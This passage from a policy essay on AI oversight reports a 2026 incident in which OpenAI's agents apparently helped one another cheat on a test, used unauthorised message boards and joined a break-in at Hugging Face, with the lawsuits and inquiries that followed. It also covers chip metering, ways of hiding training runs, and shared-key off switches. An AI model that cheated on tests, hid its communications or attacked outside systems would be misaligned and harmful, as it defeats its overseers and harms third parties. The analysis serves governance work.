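| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test | Stop the test, which they advised was not required |
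| 21 July | The public learned of the break-in from OpenAI | Ask questions, or in a prosecutor's case open an inquiry |
| Late August | Outside reviewers reported how the agents had behaved | Publish their findings |
| September | California's attorney general opened a formal investigation | Demand documents and go to court |
| October | The European Commission asked OpenAI for information | Fine the company or restrict its models in the EU |
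| 16 November | California sued | Ask a judge to order changes |
| 24 November | The Commission received OpenAI's replies | Open formal proceedings |

For the 24 days between the first two dates, OpenAI was the only party known to have both the information and the power to stop the test. A public authority first asked a court to intervene 142 days after the responders' finding.

The outside reviewers saw the most. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on the test and that 700 had joined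 the attack.

OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed the limits of the review beforehand. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how good the company's own investigation was. Greenblatt, one of the three reviewers, also notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, both of which lay outside the review. The reviewers took no payment, and reported that, apart from the removals they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

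Stanger argues that such limits generally arise because a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may examine. Her example is Meta, which rewrote its speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the Oversight Board it had set up. METR is independent of OpenAI, but it depended on OpenAI for access. After the break-in, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation, The Decoder reported. A law could require this and have a regulator choose the reviewers and the questions.

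California could issue subpoenas but, by its own account, got much less information. In its complaint, quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas from Attorney General Rob Bonta with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta counts 80 known incidents, according to Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office said the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

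OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either account.

Bonta relied on general laws against public nuisances and deceptive business practices. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. Such an order could stop those practices, but the judge would first hear both sides, which could take months or years. His office's right to advance notice from the OpenAI Foundation does not cover tests. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had joined in demanding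 answers.

The EU's AI Act may not apply to models still being tested, because it exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the act does not apply during tests but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On this reading, the duty begins only when the harm does, which is late for inspectors to step in. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January.

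The US government's own inspection scheme is voluntary and largely secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, laboratories give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that the National Security Agency selects by a classified method. Stanger reports that officials sent the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies and will not publish them. The public can't judge an inspector without seeing its rules, though some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. A better compromise would let the regulator see everything and the public see the rules, the findings and a reason for each deletion.

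### Staff who speak out

Inspectors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Early in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

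OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but the company has not published details. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right.

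The dispute still shows a gap in the law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, protects employees whose job is to handle serious safety risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with it. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so an employee who told METR something the company wanted to keep quiet would have to rely on other laws, even if the company had invited METR in.

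Legislators could extend the protection to staff who deal with any evaluator the regulator has approved, and require companies to give written reasons for dismissing them. Companies would still need to punish real leaks, so an independent body would have to hear disputed cases quickly. The three researchers addressed their letter to the committee that Kolter chairs, which can delay a model but has no known power to reinstate an employee.

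### When the owner is a state

Public ownership can make it harder to sue over a data centre. American law generally lets people sue foreign states over commercial activities, so Abu Dhabi's MGX would probably have no immunity in a dispute about an American lease. Collecting money from a state that refuses to pay is harder than suing it. The US government, which will own the gas plant beside the Ohio campus, can be sued only where Congress has consented, and Congress has not consented to negligence claims over officials' policy choices.

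International organisations have often had broader protection. As the American member of Intelsat, a treaty organisation, the private company COMSAT had protection that its competitors lacked. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that COMSAT was immune from a competitor's antitrust claims over what it had done in that role.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank's private-lending arm over a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations have no more immunity than foreign states. The lower courts still dismissed the case because the harmful conduct took place mainly in India. If Kenyans sued a Washington-based compute organisation over a campus it had financed beside their homes, US courts could dismiss their case for the same reason.

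States could waive immunity in the founding treaty for claims over injury, pollution and broken contracts, and name a court near the site to hear them. The World Bank took a more modest step in 1993 with its Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people harmed by the Bank's projects. The panel reports to the Bank's board and can't order compensation, so it provides some accountability but no control.

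### Meters that work now and meters that don't

Technology might let overseers see more without relying on what companies tell them. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips, and those that work today are mostly ordinary. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long, and can suspend an account. Inspectors can visit buildings, and electricity meters can reveal a very large cluster, though meter readings alone can't show whether it is training AI or, say, modelling the climate.

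Software can also sort workloads by their pattern of power and network use, and in cooperative tests it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. When training runs are rare, however, most flags can be wrong. If a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five flags in six would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to hide training runs.

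Customers can also split their work among several providers. According to one study that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have been hidden by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs. Cloud records reveal this only if providers share them.

The technology to check a chip's location is close to ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million over several years. Location checks would help to catch smuggled chips, but would not show what the chips are being used for.

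Counting a chip's calculations reliably is much further off. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner could tamper with them. Protected areas on the chip can certify what a single processor has run, but not yet a training run across thousands. Ansari uses an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The first chips in Milam County, due by the end of 2028, would not have them.

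### Who would hold the keys

The most ambitious proposals would build the control into the chip itself. Each chip would have an allowance that counts down as it works, and would stop or slow drastically unless it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. If several governments had to sign, no single one could control the chips. Ansari classes the off switch as needing research and rates shared control of training runs as speculative, since no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

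The purpose of the signatures matters as much as the number the lock requires. Suppose nine parties hold keys and six must sign. If the signatures disable the chips, any six parties can stop them and any four can prevent a stop by refusing to sign. If the signatures renew a licence the chips need to run, six parties must sign to keep them running, and any four can stop them by not signing. People who fear an accident will prefer the renewal lock, while states that fear blackmail will prefer the lock that takes six signatures to disable the chips.

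A shared lock that needs six of nine keys to disable chips protects well against key theft. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of obtaining any one key, the chance of obtaining at least six would be about one in 870,000. But the same rule can delay a shutdown in an emergency. If each keyholder had a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable, fewer than six would answer about one time in twelve.

Both calculations assume that the holders are independent. Most of the states that design and make the chips, which are the obvious candidates, rely on the United States for their defence. If Washington held one key and could direct five other holders, it could control a six-of-nine lock by itself. Some keys would have to go to states with different interests, including some that host data centres and some that only use the models, and the developer could not hold a key that let it block a stop. Many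 governments would still object. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such schemes, works with its members' consent and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

Cutting off electricity is a cruder way to stop a campus, but it is already possible. Michigan's regulators have ordered DTE to cut off the Saline Township campus before its other customers in a grid emergency, and a legislature could make a safety order another reason to do so. Cutting the power would stop every customer using the site, including harmless ones, and would not erase copies of a model held elsewhere. A utility also loses this control when a campus generates its own power. If the Ohio campus depends on the federally owned plant next door, the US government could cut its power without any other country's agreement.
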